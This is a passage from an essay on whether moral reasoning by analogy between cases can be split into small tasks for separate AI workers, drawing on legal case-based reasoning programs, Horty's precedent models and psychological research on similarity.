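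Choosing the paradigm can be divided into one subquestion for each earlier case. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) assigns a separate language-model agent to each earlier case to judge whether it is relevant to the new one. The earlier cases stay as ordinary text, and only the new case becomes a list of factors, so each agent needs only its own case and that list. The agents' judgments therefore depend on what the list includes. An agent assigned to the Tuskegee case, for example, can recognise that help was withheld in the new case only if that factor is on the list.

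It also isn't always clear what kind of case to look for. At a meeting in Arras's hospital, a family wanted to wind down aggressive treatment in intensive care, and some of the staff objected that the unit existed to provide it. Arras's colleague Nancy Dubler suggested that the case was really about how to offer hospice care inside the unit, and both sides welcomed the idea. A search for earlier disputes about withdrawing treatment would probably have missed this way of seeing the case. Arras attributes Dubler's skill to experience, imagination and good judgment, and says that no rule governs it.

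A short brief does most harm when an agent has to judge relevance. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* gives the example of an AI that is driving someone to an important meeting when there is a pigeon in the road. Running it over matters very little if it is a common city pigeon, and a great deal if it is the last male passenger pigeon. An agent needs the full context to judge this, but sending the full context to every agent defeats the purpose of dividing the work. A commenter who had been working with Ought replied that the moral problems could be isolated in very specific questions, which could then be tested especially thoroughly. The tree does isolate them, and a supervisor could put ten workers on the question about filming, but all ten would see the same sentence and none would know about page 31.

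A better reply is to let workers answer conditionally. The worker could report that filming is harmless provided that someone is still feeding the residents, and the worker above could then catch the problem by sending a further subquestion to check the plan. This works only if workers think of the right provisos and there are few enough to check. If the relevance of each feature depended on ten other yes-or-no facts in no simple pattern, a complete answer would have to cover 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and reading the file would be quicker.

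The combination test is hardest to pass at the final comparison. It was easy on the ordinary run because the reports agreed. Once the Tuskegee study is among the paradigms, the families' consent and the ethics committee support one verdict and the unfed residents support another, so somebody has to decide which matters more. In the transit example that Christiano and colleagues use to argue for amplification, workers estimate construction costs by finding comparable projects, looking up what those cost, and working out how the new project differs and how that is likely to change the price. This is also reasoning from case to case, but the workers can treat each difference as a sum of money to add or subtract, whereas nobody has a comparable scale for consent and hunger.

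McLaren and Ashley's program TRUTH-TELLER shows how much of the comparison can be done without making that decision. It compares pairs of dilemmas about telling the truth. In one pair, Victor is a young lawyer who has never handled the kind of transaction his client needs, and Terry is a Little League coach who discovers in mid-season that his star player is three months too old. The program matches the reasons in the two cases, adjusts their strength, selects the points worth arguing and writes them up. It gives fairness more weight in Victor's case because clients place a high degree of trust in their lawyers, and it finds that Terry has the extra reason of setting children an example. It concludes that one could argue that either man has the stronger case for honesty, and it does not choose between them.

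Five ethicists, Strong among them, gave twenty of these comparisons an average of 6.3 out of 10 for reasonableness. Two comparisons that people had written averaged 8.2, though two texts on other pairs of cases are a thin basis for measuring the gap. That is a respectable score for a program from 1995. But it received each case as a ready-made diagram of people, actions and reasons, and somebody else chose the pairs. It therefore did the middle of the tree and left three of the suspect steps to people. (Whether a program can compute the final comparison from a list of factors is a separate question.)

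### Why being able to run any algorithm is not enough

Ought claims that a tree of workspaces is computationally universal, meaning that it can run any algorithm, which might seem to settle the matter in favour of division. For instance, the workers could act as the interpreter for a programming language, each carrying out one small step of a program and passing on the result. In a December progress update, Ought (2018) described an example, a system that learned to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language made entirely of functions. After seeing answers to two small examples, it could evaluate every later expression automatically, including ones that loop for ever.

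If any algorithm for comparing cases exists, a tree of subquestions can run it. One probably does exist, at least if the brain is a kind of computer. An enormous tree of clerks doing arithmetic could then simulate Albert Jonsen and return his verdict on the nursing home case, and no clerk would need to know any ethics. But nobody has the program the clerks would need. The simulation also would not meet the particularist's objection, because the simulated Jonsen would still make the moral judgment as a whole.

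The useful question is whether workers with 15 minutes each could find a suitable algorithm themselves. Ought accepts this in its talk, predicting that when the framework fails on a problem, the reason will be that short tasks did not combine into a way of finding the right program. As a remedy, Ought proposes subquestions about how to decompose the problem, and workers can go up another level and ask how to look for a good approach. In the nursing-home case, whoever writes the algorithm needs to think of asking "Will anyone go without care because of this study?" Someone who knows the history of research scandals would include that question at once, but a worker who doesn't would have to discover its importance from scratch, through other people who also have 15 minutes.

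The talk describes this kind of problem as particularly hard. Its example is an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook, which readers can solve because they have already worked through dozens of easier ones and built up concepts along the way. A casuist's practical wisdom seems to grow in much the same way. Workers answering moral questions have one advantage over those answering mathematical ones, because any adult already has decades of experience with lies, promises and sick relatives. Recipes can also improve. After a disaster like page 31, somebody adds a question to the list, and the next tree includes it. That would make the tree reliable on the kinds of case that have gone wrong before, but it could still fail on new kinds.

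### Error along a chain of analogies

A tree that handles many cases will probably store its verdicts and later treat them as settled cases. Casuists do something similar when a once-marginal case becomes a paradigm. The danger is that each verdict then rests on the one before. Starting from the toddler study, the tree approves filming residents at meals. By analogy, it then approves offering them different foods while filming, then adding an appetite stimulant, then sedating those who push the spoon away, then tube-feeding those who still refuse. Each proposal closely resembles the last, but the final one is force-feeding people for research.

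The arithmetic is discouraging even if no single step is especially doubtful. If each step in a chain holds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the probability that all *n* of them hold is *pⁿ*. For ten steps at 95 per cent,

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

The whole chain holds about 60 per cent of the time. Raising each step to 99 per cent lifts this to about 90 per cent, and each step would need to reach about 99.5 per cent for the chain to be as reliable as a single 95 per cent step. These figures slightly understate how often the verdict is right, because a chain with a bad step can still reach the right verdict by luck.

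Engineers have found a striking way round this for some tasks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with twenty disks. That takes just over a million moves, and a system that went wrong on one move in a hundred would expect to fail after about a hundred. They gave each move to a separate model call that saw little else, and sampled answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability *p* and has a single rival, it wins the vote with probability

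*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*).

If *p* is 95 per cent and the lead is three votes, each step is about 99.985 per cent reliable, and all ten steps in a chain are correct more than 99.8 per cent of the time.

The method works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, and found that errors clustered on a few hard steps. On the larger puzzles, some models got those steps wrong more than half the time, and in the same way, so adding votes only made the wrong answer more likely to win. Later calls couldn't correct the error because each one received only the current position.

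Moral errors seem more likely to be of this kind than slips in moving disks. Ten workers from a society that has little regard for patients with dementia will unanimously make the same mistake about what those patients are owed. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models struggled with largely different steps, which is a reason to want workers of varied backgrounds. Their main remedy was to give up some of the isolation. When the votes disagreed, the model worked out eight moves at a time from both the current position and the one before, so that a bad move could be detected from its consequences. The o4-mini model could then solve puzzles with up to 13 pieces a side, while strict division failed beyond 11.

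For a chain of analogies, the natural equivalent is to compare each new case with the original paradigm as well as with its neighbour. Someone who compares the tube-feeding proposal with the toddler study will see at once that the researchers have gone from watching meals to forcing them. The check is good at catching this sort of drift, where small steps add up to a large change. It also catches some outright mistakes. Suppose it detects three broken chains in four and never rejects a sound one. About 86 per cent of the ten-step verdicts that pass would then rest on a sound chain, up from 60 per cent without it. *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* includes a similar check, because the judgment in Jonsen's line of cases still depends on a comparison with the paradigm.

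The check cannot correct a bad choice of paradigm, or a summary that leaves out page 31, because both comparisons would have the same fault. The direct comparison is also difficult, since a casuist's confidence falls with distance from the paradigm. Intermediate cases are attractive because they break a long comparison into short ones. Even so, a direct comparison that was right only 70 per cent of the time would be a better guide than a ten-link chain that holds 60 per cent of the time. The worker making the direct comparison would need to know a good deal more about both cases than a sentence or two could convey.

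## Can relevant similarity be computed from a list of factors?

The difficulty in the nursing-home tree came at the final comparison, where one worker had to weigh the families' consent against the residents' hunger. Judges face a similar problem when precedents conflict, and researchers in artificial intelligence and law have been writing programs to address it since the 1980s. These programs represent each case as a list of factors, features that count for or against a verdict, and compare the lists. Nobody has decomposed case comparison further, and a worker could do parts of it without knowing what the factors mean.

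### HYPO and CATO

HYPO, a computer program that Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed in the 1980s, used stored real cases from American trade secret law to construct both sides' arguments about a new case. In a typical case, a company sues a competitor for stealing a secret.

Suppose the company made its staff sign confidentiality agreements, but anyone could have discovered the secret by taking the product apart. The company's lawyer cites an earlier case in which the owner of the secret had confidentiality agreements and won. The competitor's lawyer distinguishes that case because nobody could have reverse-engineered the earlier product. She may also offer a counterexample, a case in which the owner had agreements, sold a product that was easy to take apart, and lost. The company's lawyer might then distinguish the counterexample because that owner had also described the secret at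 a trade fair. All these moves depend on which factors two cases share and which they don't, so a program can find them by comparing lists, though HYPO left the decision to people.

CATO, which Ashley built with Vincent Aleven in the 1990s, taught the same moves to law students. People supplied its criteria of relevance. According to a short account in *Abstracts of Poster Presentations*, CATO had to explain these criteria to students and let its designers, and eventually teachers and students, change them.

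### When does a precedent bind?

HYPO could show that a precedent supported one side without showing that the other side had to lose. The philosopher John Horty later gave two definitions of when a precedent settles a new case.

His result model relies on a fortiori reasoning, in which a conclusion that held in a weaker case must also hold in a stronger one. A precedent binds if the new case has at least the same factors for the winning side and no further factors against it. Let pro(c) be the factors that favoured the verdict in precedent c, and con(c) the factors that opposed it. Let pro(x) and con(x) be the factors that favour and oppose the same verdict in a new case x. With ⊆ meaning "is contained in", the precedent binds when

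pro(c) ⊆ pro(x) and con(x) ⊆ con(c).

Courts can break this rule. In a trade-secret example from *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), the plaintiff wins one case but loses another with more factors in the plaintiff's favor and fewer in the defendant's. No consistent view of how the factors compare could justify both decisions.

The result model makes precedents easy to escape, because the new case must match every favourable factor in the precedent, including any that made no difference to the judge. Horty's reason model avoids this by recording what the judge relied on. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines a case's reason as those favourable factors that the judge considers sufficient to support the outcome, given all the factors against it. Each decision ranks its reason above the opposing factors,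 and later judges may not reverse the ranking. Prakken (2021), in *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint*, found simple ways to check whether a precedent forces a decision by looking at the relevant differences between the two cases. For the reason model, the check amounts to

reason(c) ⊆ pro(x) and con(x) ⊆ con(c).

If the judge relied on every favourable factor, the two conditions are the same, so the result model is a special case of the reason model.

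### Two precedents and three promises

The same method works on a moral question, such as when someone may break a promise to help somebody else. Here is an invented example.

Anna has promised to meet a friend for lunch. On the way, she finds an injured cyclist on an empty road. Her friend is already waiting at the restaurant, but they could have lunch another day. Everyone agrees that Anna should stop, because the cyclist is hurt and nobody else can help. Ben has promised to drive a neighbour to a job interview. While she waits outside, a colleague rings to ask for help carrying a sofa upstairs, and nobody else is free. Everyone agrees that Ben should keep his promise, because his neighbour would otherwise lose her chance of the job.

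Three new cases arise. Carla is on her way to a lunch much like Anna's when she finds an old man who has fallen and hurt himself on a deserted path. Dan's situation is the same as Carla's, except that he is meeting his brother, whom he has already stood up twice this year. Eva is driving her neighbour to a job interview when she comes across an injured cyclist on an empty road.

| Case | Factors for breaking the promise | Factors for keeping it | Verdict |
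|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (settled) | injured, alone, postponable | waiting | Break it, because of *injured* and *alone* |
| Ben (settled) | alone | waiting, loss | Keep it, because of *loss* |
| Carla | injured, alone, postponable | waiting | Anna's case forces her to break it |
| Dan | injured, alone, postponable | waiting, repeat | Dan may follow Anna's case or distinguish it |
| Eva | injured, alone | waiting, loss | Open, with a precedent on each side |

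Carla's list includes the reason that decided Anna's case, and every factor on it for keeping the promise was also on Anna's list. To go to lunch, Carla would have to rank a waiting friend above an injured man whom nobody else can help, but in Anna's case the injured man came first. Both models therefore give the same answer.

The two models give different results if Carla's friend is emigrating that evening, so that the lunch can't be moved. Her list then loses *postponable*. In the result model Anna's case no longer binds her, but in the reason model it still does, because the verdict about Anna never relied on that factor. However, whoever draws up the list might instead record the emigration as a lasting loss to the friend, which adds a new factor for keeping the promise. Anna's case then doesn't bind Carla in either model. Prakken examines this difference between the absence of a factor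 and the presence of its opposite, which here decides whether the precedent applies in the reason model.

Dan can distinguish Anna's case because she had never let her friend down before, so either decision is consistent with the precedents. If he stops to help, he creates a new ranking, with *injured* and *alone* above *waiting* and *repeat* together, and the next person in his position will have to follow it. If he goes to lunch, he creates the opposite ranking. Almost everyone would find the choice easy, since a third missed lunch is trivial compared with an injured man on a deserted path, but nothing in the lists of factors shows that it is trivial.

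Eva's case contains the reasons from both precedents. Someone arguing for the cyclist would cite Anna's case. Someone arguing for the neighbour would reply that Anna's friend lost nothing lasting, and would offer Ben's case as a counterexample. The cyclist's side would answer that nobody was hurt in Ben's case, and HYPO provides no further moves after that. The reason model still limits the reasons Eva can give for driving on. She may drive on because her neighbour would lose the job, but she may not drive on merely because her neighbour is waiting, since under Anna's case that reason ranks below an injured cyclist with nobody else to help.

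*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* also mentions a strict model, in which a precedent binds whenever its reason applies to the new case. In that model, Eva would be obliged both to stop and to drive on. Distinguishing keeps Anna's and Ben's cases from contradicting each other.

### What separate workers could check

Checking whether a precedent binds is an ideal job for a worker with a short brief. The worker needs the new case's list of factors, the precedent's list and the precedent's reason. It then checks whether the new case includes the whole reason and whether it includes any opposing factor that the precedent lacked. Neither check requires knowing what the factors mean, so numbers could replace their names.

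Combining the answers is just as easy. If any worker answers yes and then no, the verdict from that worker's precedent applies to Carla's case. Two precedents could force opposite verdicts only if they were inconsistent. Precedents with opposite verdicts are inconsistent exactly when each one's reason is among the factors the other overrode, and workers can check for this one pair at a time. With a thousand precedents, Carla's case needs a thousand tiny tasks, and it passes both the brief test and the combination test.

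People still had to weigh a hurt cyclist against a waiting friend when they settled Anna's case. They did so knowing the whole story, and Carla's workers reuse the result. A supporter of amplification might be content with this, since workers could then apply a stock of careful judgments about whole cases to any number of new ones. It would satisfy the particularist less, because particularists never denied that people can reuse a judgment when the next case is the same or stronger.

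The stock would also need to be large. Six factors allow 2⁶ = 64 different lists. Anna's and Ben's cases settle twelve of these in the reason model and six in the result model. A few of the rest are trivial because all the factors point the same way, but most need further precedents or fresh judgment. With 26 factors, the number in a standard description of trade secret law, there are about 67 million possible lists. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) points out that this makes it far too easy to avoid a precedent, since a lawyer can usually find some factor that distinguishes it. Dan's excuse is a small example of this.

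That paper's remedy is to divide each case into issues, which are intermediate questions such as whether the information was a secret. Judges settle each issue from the few factors that bear on it, then combine the answers. In the paper's tree for trade secrets, no question depends directly on more than five factors or sub-issues, so at most 2⁵ = 32 precedents would settle any one question completely. Fewer than 150 would settle the whole tree, even with the result model.

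A tree for promises might divide the decision into three questions: whether the need for help is serious, whether the promise is weighty, and which prevails. With three factors under each of the first two questions, it would take 8 + 8 + 4 = 20 precedents to settle every case, instead of 64. Dan would probably lose his excuse, because being late for lunch a third time doesn't make a promise weighty. But the worker at the top would see only that the need is serious and the promise weighty, and would have to give the same answer for a job interview as for a last visit to a dying parent. The tree needs fewer precedents because it hides details from workers higher up, which is harmless only if those details wouldn't change their answers.

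### Two programs that compared moral cases

Truth-Teller, the program that compared the inexperienced lawyer Victor with the baseball coach Terry, came out of this work on law. McLaren and Ashley hoped to eventually build a full model of casuistry like Strong's, or Jonsen and Toulmin's.

Truth-Teller allowed the strength of a reason to vary with the circumstances. It had a catalogue of about 80 relationships, such as family and professional ties, with rules about what each implies. One of these rules gave Victor his stronger reason to be fair. The program counted one reason as stronger than another if more was at stake, or if it did better on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and worse on none. The second test is a fortiori reasoning again, applied to single reasons. If the stakes were equal and one reason involved more trust but the other was better supported by principle,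 the program did not rank them.

The program also had rules for recognising a poor comparison. In another dilemma, Josh meets a man he knows from the newspaper to be a murderer. The man has killed two of his three ex-wives and asks where the third lives. When Truth-Teller compared Josh with Victor, it did much as a casuist would. It reported that the dilemmas were hard to compare because only Josh's decision put a life at risk, and it did not go on to argue about who had the stronger reason to be honest.

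The five ethicists marked Truth-Teller's comparisons as they would mark undergraduates' short answers, without knowing which texts came from a program. They marked each text for reasonableness, completeness and sensitivity to context. The program's twenty comparisons averaged 6.2 out of 10 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context, while the two texts written by people averaged 7.7 and 7.8. Two of the program's comparisons beat one of the human texts on every measure. When the ethicists marked a set of five comparisons that all involved Victor, the average for sensitivity to context rose to 7.0. McLaren and Ashley suspected that seeing the set had helped the ethicists appreciate what the program was doing.

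Several of the ethicists complained that the program never considered what would follow if the facts were different. This is a serious gap, because changing one fact and checking whether the verdict changes is a good way to find out which facts matter. HYPO had used hypothetical cases for this purpose, and the evaluation led McLaren and Ashley to consider something similar.

McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, searched for the cases worth comparing, which Truth-Teller had left to people. It used the published opinions of a board that rules on the ethics of professional engineers. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, started from the problem that principles are too abstract to apply by deduction. After studying hundreds of opinions, he proposed that the board gradually gives a principle its meaning by linking it to the facts of particular cases. SIROCCO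 stored these links and used them to suggest which principles and past cases might be relevant to a new problem. It did this better than both a version without the links and a program that searched the full text of the opinions. *Capturing the Dialectic Between Principles and Cases* (2004) treats the improvement as evidence that principles and cases inform each other.

So relevance can be partly predicted from how experts have used similar facts before. But SIROCCO's information about relevance came from a board whose members had read each case whole, and people had to translate every case into a restricted language before the program could use it. McLaren and Ashley (1999) built a web tool to make those translations more consistent, and tested whether small changes in a case's description affected what the program retrieved. Both efforts suggest that there is no single obvious way to describe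 a case.

Language models can now do much of the translating. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) describes a successor to SIROCCO in which a model extracts nine kinds of component from a case, including roles, obligations and actions, and a person reviews them. In a demonstration using a case about an engineer who relied on AI without the competence to check its work, the system extracted 134 items, the user corrected a handful, and the system compared the case with 23 similar precedents. A dissertation on the same system, *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026), found that searching by components more often recovered the precedents that boards had cited than searching by text similarity did.

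However, the demonstration case included the board's own analysis, so experts had already explained which facts mattered. A new case would come without that analysis, and experiments are needed to show how well models can find the factors from the facts alone. With a list of 134 items, someone could also distinguish almost any precedent, so an a fortiori test would rarely require following one. ProEthica avoids this problem because it uses its lists to find precedents for people to consider.

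### Must a factor always count the same way?

Horty's models start from factors that somebody has already found, each with a fixed polarity. The factor *waiting*, for example, counts in favor of keeping a promise in every case that contains it. But suppose Carla's friend is waiting for her to return a knife, which he plans to attack his flatmate with. His waiting is then a reason for her to be late, as the holism of reasons allows. Someone could repair the list by dividing *waiting* into a harmless kind and a dangerous kind, but only after noticing the difference, and the next case might require another division.

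Researchers in AI and law know that the assumption is artificial. Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2026), in *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning*, note that it may be unrealistic to assume that every feature has a known direction, or that precedents never contradict one another. Some recent work infers from decided cases which features are factors and which side each one favours. That would help a program that has no direction for *waiting*, but an inferred direction can still be wrong in the case of the friend with the knife.

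Rotolo and colleagues instead describe the reasoning inside each case with rules, which can attach a conclusion to a combination of facts. In one of their examples, one rule permits a defendant who acted in good faith not to pay if the contract is void, and another obliges the defendant to pay if it is not void. Similarly, one rule could make *waiting* a reason to keep a promise, and another could make it a reason for delay when the person waiting is dangerous. If rules conflict, a stated order of priority can decide between them. A computer can work out the conclusions quickly, in time that grows only polynomially with the number and size of the rules. Writing the rules and priorities is the slow part, and it takes the kind of judgment that the particularist says cannot be written down in advance.

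### Degrees, families and values

Yes-or-no factors are also crude, since *injured* covers both a sprained wrist and a severed artery. HYPO used dimensions, which record how strongly a feature favours one side. With dimensions, a precedent about a broken leg and a friend who waits twenty minutes would also apply to a case with the same injury and a ten-minute wait.

Horty reports in *Modifying the reason model* (2020) that adding dimensions unexpectedly made the reason model equivalent to the result model. Roughly, this happens because any value on a dimension can provide a reason for either side. Suppose Anna could have moved her lunch to the next day, but Carla can only move hers to next month. "It would mean a delay of at least a month" is now a reason for Carla to keep her promise, and no such reason was outweighed in Anna's case. The precedent therefore doesn't bind Carla, even though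 nobody relied on how soon Anna could rearrange her lunch. A precedent would bind only when the new case was at least as strong on every dimension, as in the result model. Horty proposed a modification that keeps the two models distinct, while Prakken criticised earlier versions by Horty and Adam Rigoni and offered an alternative.

CATO dealt with different but related factors by arranging them in a hierarchy under more general ones. Suppose Carla had found a lost child instead of an injured man. Anna's case would not bind her, because the child isn't hurt. A similar hierarchy for promises could place *injured* and *lost* under *in danger*, and someone citing Anna's case could use this to downplay the difference. An opponent could emphasise the difference by pointing out that an injury may get worse by the minute. The hierarchy helps both of them argue, but somebody still has to decide whose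 argument is better.

In *Theory Based Explanation of Case Law Domains*, Bench-Capon and Sartor also link factors to values. In their view, reasoning with cases means constructing a theory that explains past decisions, then using and evaluating it. Anna's case might show that safety matters more than convenience, and Carla could apply that ranking to the lost child even though no precedent involves one. Values let people apply a few precedents to many more new cases than lists of factors do. But a general ranking of safety above convenience is open to the particularist's objection to Jonsen.

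### When no precedent binds

Values do not help Eva much. Safety outranks convenience in Anna's case, and a neighbour's livelihood outranks a colleague's convenience in Ben's, but neither case shows how to rank safety against livelihood. Most hard cases in ethics are probably like this, with a serious consideration on each side and no precedent for ranking them.

The reason model leaves Eva free to decide either way, and her decision then constrains everyone after her. Two trees that started with the same precedents could decide her case differently, each remain consistent, and disagree about more and more later cases. Consistency is therefore a rather weak standard for a moral reasoner. A judge with discretion has recognised authority to use it, but a tree of workers would need some other justification for its choice.

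The models can still show where a tree requires judgment. In Eva's case, the unsettled question is whether *injured* and *alone* together outweigh *waiting* and *loss*. A program could find that question and send it to a person, while deciding cases like Carla's itself. This would be useful, especially if hard cases were rare.

However, the person who received the question would soon ask how badly the cyclist is hurt, how long it would take to help, and whether the employer would see the neighbour an hour later. A question like Eva's therefore fails the brief test. Most people in Eva's position would also try phoning an ambulance and then the employer, an option no one would find by comparing the two lists.

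## Can a judgment of similarity be split into smaller judgments?

In the 1970s the psychologist Amos Tversky used something like the factor lists of AI and law. He described objects as sets of features and compared the sets to predict how similar the objects would seem to people. While Horty's models only determine whether a precedent binds, Tversky's model gives every pair of cases a degree of similarity, so it would give an answer even in the case of Eva, who met an injured cyclist while driving her neighbour to a job interview.

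### The contrast model

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, called his proposal the contrast model. If A and B are the feature sets of two objects a and b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

A ∩ B contains the features that both objects have, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent the features are, and θ, α and β are weights of zero or more. Shared features raise similarity and distinctive features lower it. Tversky proved that some choice of f and weights will reproduce a person's similarity judgments if those judgments satisfy five assumptions. The most important assumption for splitting the judgment is independence, which requires that the joint effect of any two of the three components not depend on the third.

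Eva's case shares *injured*, *alone* and *waiting* with Anna's, where the verdict was to break the promise. It shares *alone*, *waiting* and *loss* with Ben's, where the verdict was to keep it. Suppose *injured* has a prominence of 1.5 and every other feature has a prominence of 1, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

| Question | Anna's case | Ben's case | Nearer precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How similar is Eva's case to this precedent? | 3.5 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 2.5 | 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 | Anna's |
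| How similar is this precedent to Eva's case? | 3.5 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 2.5 | 3 − 0.3 = 2.7 | Ben's |

Eva should stop for the cyclist if the cases are compared in one direction, and drive on if they are compared in the other. The numbers are invented, but people's judgments of similarity do depend on direction. Tversky thought that we focus on the subject of a comparison, so its distinctive features count for more than those of the thing it is compared to (α > β). Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the statement "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. In another experiment, he and Yoav Cohen flashed pairs of letters on a screen. People mistook a letter for one that contained all its lines, such as F for E, 17.1 per cent of the time, and made the opposite mistake 12.4 per cent of the time.

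The answer also depends on whether people are asked about similarity or difference. When one group was asked which pair of countries was more similar, 67 per cent chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When another group was asked which pair was more different, 70 per cent also chose the Germanys. People knew more about the two Germanys, so they could think of more shared features and more differences. If a supervisor asks one worker which precedent is most similar to the new case and another which is most different from it, both could name the same precedent.

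Still, Tversky also reports the most encouraging result for splitting a similarity judgment into smaller ones. He asked 40 people to list the features of twelve vehicles, one vehicle at a time, with 70 seconds for each. A separate group of 48 rated how similar the vehicles were. Counting the shared and distinctive features on the lists gave a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings, and taking account of how often people mentioned each feature raised it to 0.87. A formula could therefore predict the ratings fairly well using lists from people who hadn't been asked to compare the vehicles. Vehicles are an easy case, though, because everyone knows roughly what a bus is for and the ratings had no practical consequences.

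### Does the company matter?

Tversky also argued that similarity depends on what else is under consideration. He asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49 per cent picked Sweden and 36 per cent Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14 per cent and Hungary rose to 60. He proposed that people sort the countries into groups and then give more weight to the features they sorted by. With Poland among the choices, the natural division in 1977 was between communist and non-communist countries, which put Austria with Sweden. Replacing Poland with Norway made the natural division geographical, so Austria was grouped with Hungary.

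Another explanation is that Norway may take votes from Sweden because the two are so similar, as similar candidates split the vote in an election. Sweden and Norway together received 40 per cent in the second version, compared with Sweden's 49 per cent in the first. With 35 people in each group, that is a difference of about three people. Later replications that ruled out vote-splitting found no sign of a remaining effect, so this famous example is weak evidence that a feature's weight depends on which options are being compared.

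*Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) provides better evidence, using ratings instead of votes. On a scale of 1 to 9, students rated the similarity of black and white 2.2 when they saw only that pair, and 4.0 when they compared black with both white and red. Black and white are opposites, but adding red makes it easier to notice that neither has a hue. In one set, the order reversed. Students rated sunrise as more similar to sunbeam (5.2) than to sunset (4.6) when they saw the pairs separately, but more similar to sunset (6.4) than to sunbeam (5.7) when they saw all three words together.

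This is a problem for the nursing-home tree, where a separate worker compares the new case with each paradigm. A worker who sees only the hypothermia experiments may use a different standard from a colleague who sees only the toddler study, and their ratings then can't sensibly go into one ranking. Having workers choose between two paradigms at a time wouldn't always solve this, because Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, found that such choices can reliably run in a circle, with A closer to the target than B, B closer than C, and C closer than A. No rule for combining those answers could identify the closest paradigm, since each one is judged less close than another.

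### Comparing things changes what we see in them

Tversky's contrast model takes a list of features as given. He acknowledged that people first extract this limited list of relevant features from everything they know, but *On the similarity of features* argues that the extraction already relies on similarity. To put *injured* on the lists for both Anna's cyclist and Carla's old man, somebody must already have judged a road accident and a fall to be alike.

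Medin and colleagues tested whether the features people list for a thing depend on what it is compared with. They drew ambiguous figures, one of which could be seen as a comb with either three or four prongs. Each student saw an ambiguous figure beside an unambiguous partner and listed similarities and differences. Per set of drawings, students described the ambiguous figure in a way that fitted its partner an average of 15.75 times, and in a way that fitted the alternative they weren't shown 4.86 times. Students who saw the ambiguous comb beside a three-pronged one said it had three prongs, and those who saw it beside a four-pronged one said it had four, with one a little warped. They did this even when listing differences. With unambiguous figures, students instead mostly mentioned the features that set the figure apart from its partner.

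Comparing two things also brings up properties that people don't mention when they describe one of them alone. Medin and colleagues informally asked people to list the properties of candy bars, and no one said that cinemas sell them. When people compared candy bars with popcorn, being sold in cinemas was by far the most common answer.

In the nursing-home tree, workers list the features of each case separately. A worker might well report the filming but leave out the rule on page 31 that staff must not help residents eat. A worker comparing the plan with the Tuskegee study would have a reason to look for anything the residents will go without. The fix is to give the worker both cases and ask for a comparison. This makes the brief longer, but it is still much shorter than one containing everything a casuist knows. The smallest useful task is then a comparison, so workers can't prepare one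 neutral list of features for each case and reuse it for every paradigm.

Medin and colleagues defended similarity against the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called it a "quack". Goodman objected that any two things are alike in countless ways, so calling them similar is empty until someone says in what respect. Medin and colleagues answered that the process of comparing supplies the respects, in orderly ways that psychologists can study. This is a fair answer for psychology but less reassuring in ethics, because an orderly process can pick out the wrong respects. A student who sees a fourth prong because the neighbouring comb has one does no harm, but a doctor could read consent into Debbie's five words because the case compared with hers involved a clear request.

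### Matching structures instead of features

Some of the best analogies compare things that share hardly any features. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, argued that an analogy carries over relations between objects and drops the objects' own attributes. When the atom is compared to the solar system, the electron revolves around the nucleus as a planet revolves around the sun, but the nucleus isn't yellow or hot like the sun.

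Not every relation carries over either. The sun is hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass has a counterpart in the atom. Gentner explains this with the systematicity principle, that people prefer relations belonging to a connected system. Mass is tied to attraction and motion by further relations, such as causation, while temperature is not. Under this theory, relevance depends only on how statements connect and not on what they are about, so a worker could apply it without any moral sense.

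The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program that Gentner helped develop in the 1980s, does the matching. *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) describes three phases, which the mealtime study can illustrate. Suppose we describe Tuskegee by saying that researchers wanted undisturbed observations, that this caused them to withhold treatment from the men, and that withholding it caused the men harm. The description of the new study has the same pattern, with residents in place of the men and help with eating in place of treatment.

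1. The program finds every local match between the two descriptions, whether or not the matches are compatible. It pairs withholding with withholding and harm with harm, and so pairs the men with the residents. If one description mentions that the men trusted the researchers and the other that the residents' families trust them, it pairs the men with the families as well.
2. It marks the conflicts, since nobody may have two counterparts, and gathers compatible matches into connected clusters called kernels. A match scores more if it belongs to a larger linked structure, so the kernel about withholding scores well and the one about trust scores badly.
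3. It starts a mapping with the best kernel and adds others, one at a time, as long as they are compatible with what is already there. The pairing of the men with the families drops out.

The program can then produce a casuist's argument by matching symbols. If the Tuskegee description includes the statement that withholding treatment was wrong, the program will output the possible inference that withholding help with meals is wrong too.

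The first phase is very easy to divide, because a worker with one statement from each case can tell whether both are about withholding something. The second phase needs workers who can tell whether two matches give one person two counterparts. The third phase covers the whole comparison, but whoever does it needs only the scores and a list of conflicts, and doesn't have to know anything about Tuskegee. So a task can cover the whole comparison without requiring anyone to understand the whole case.

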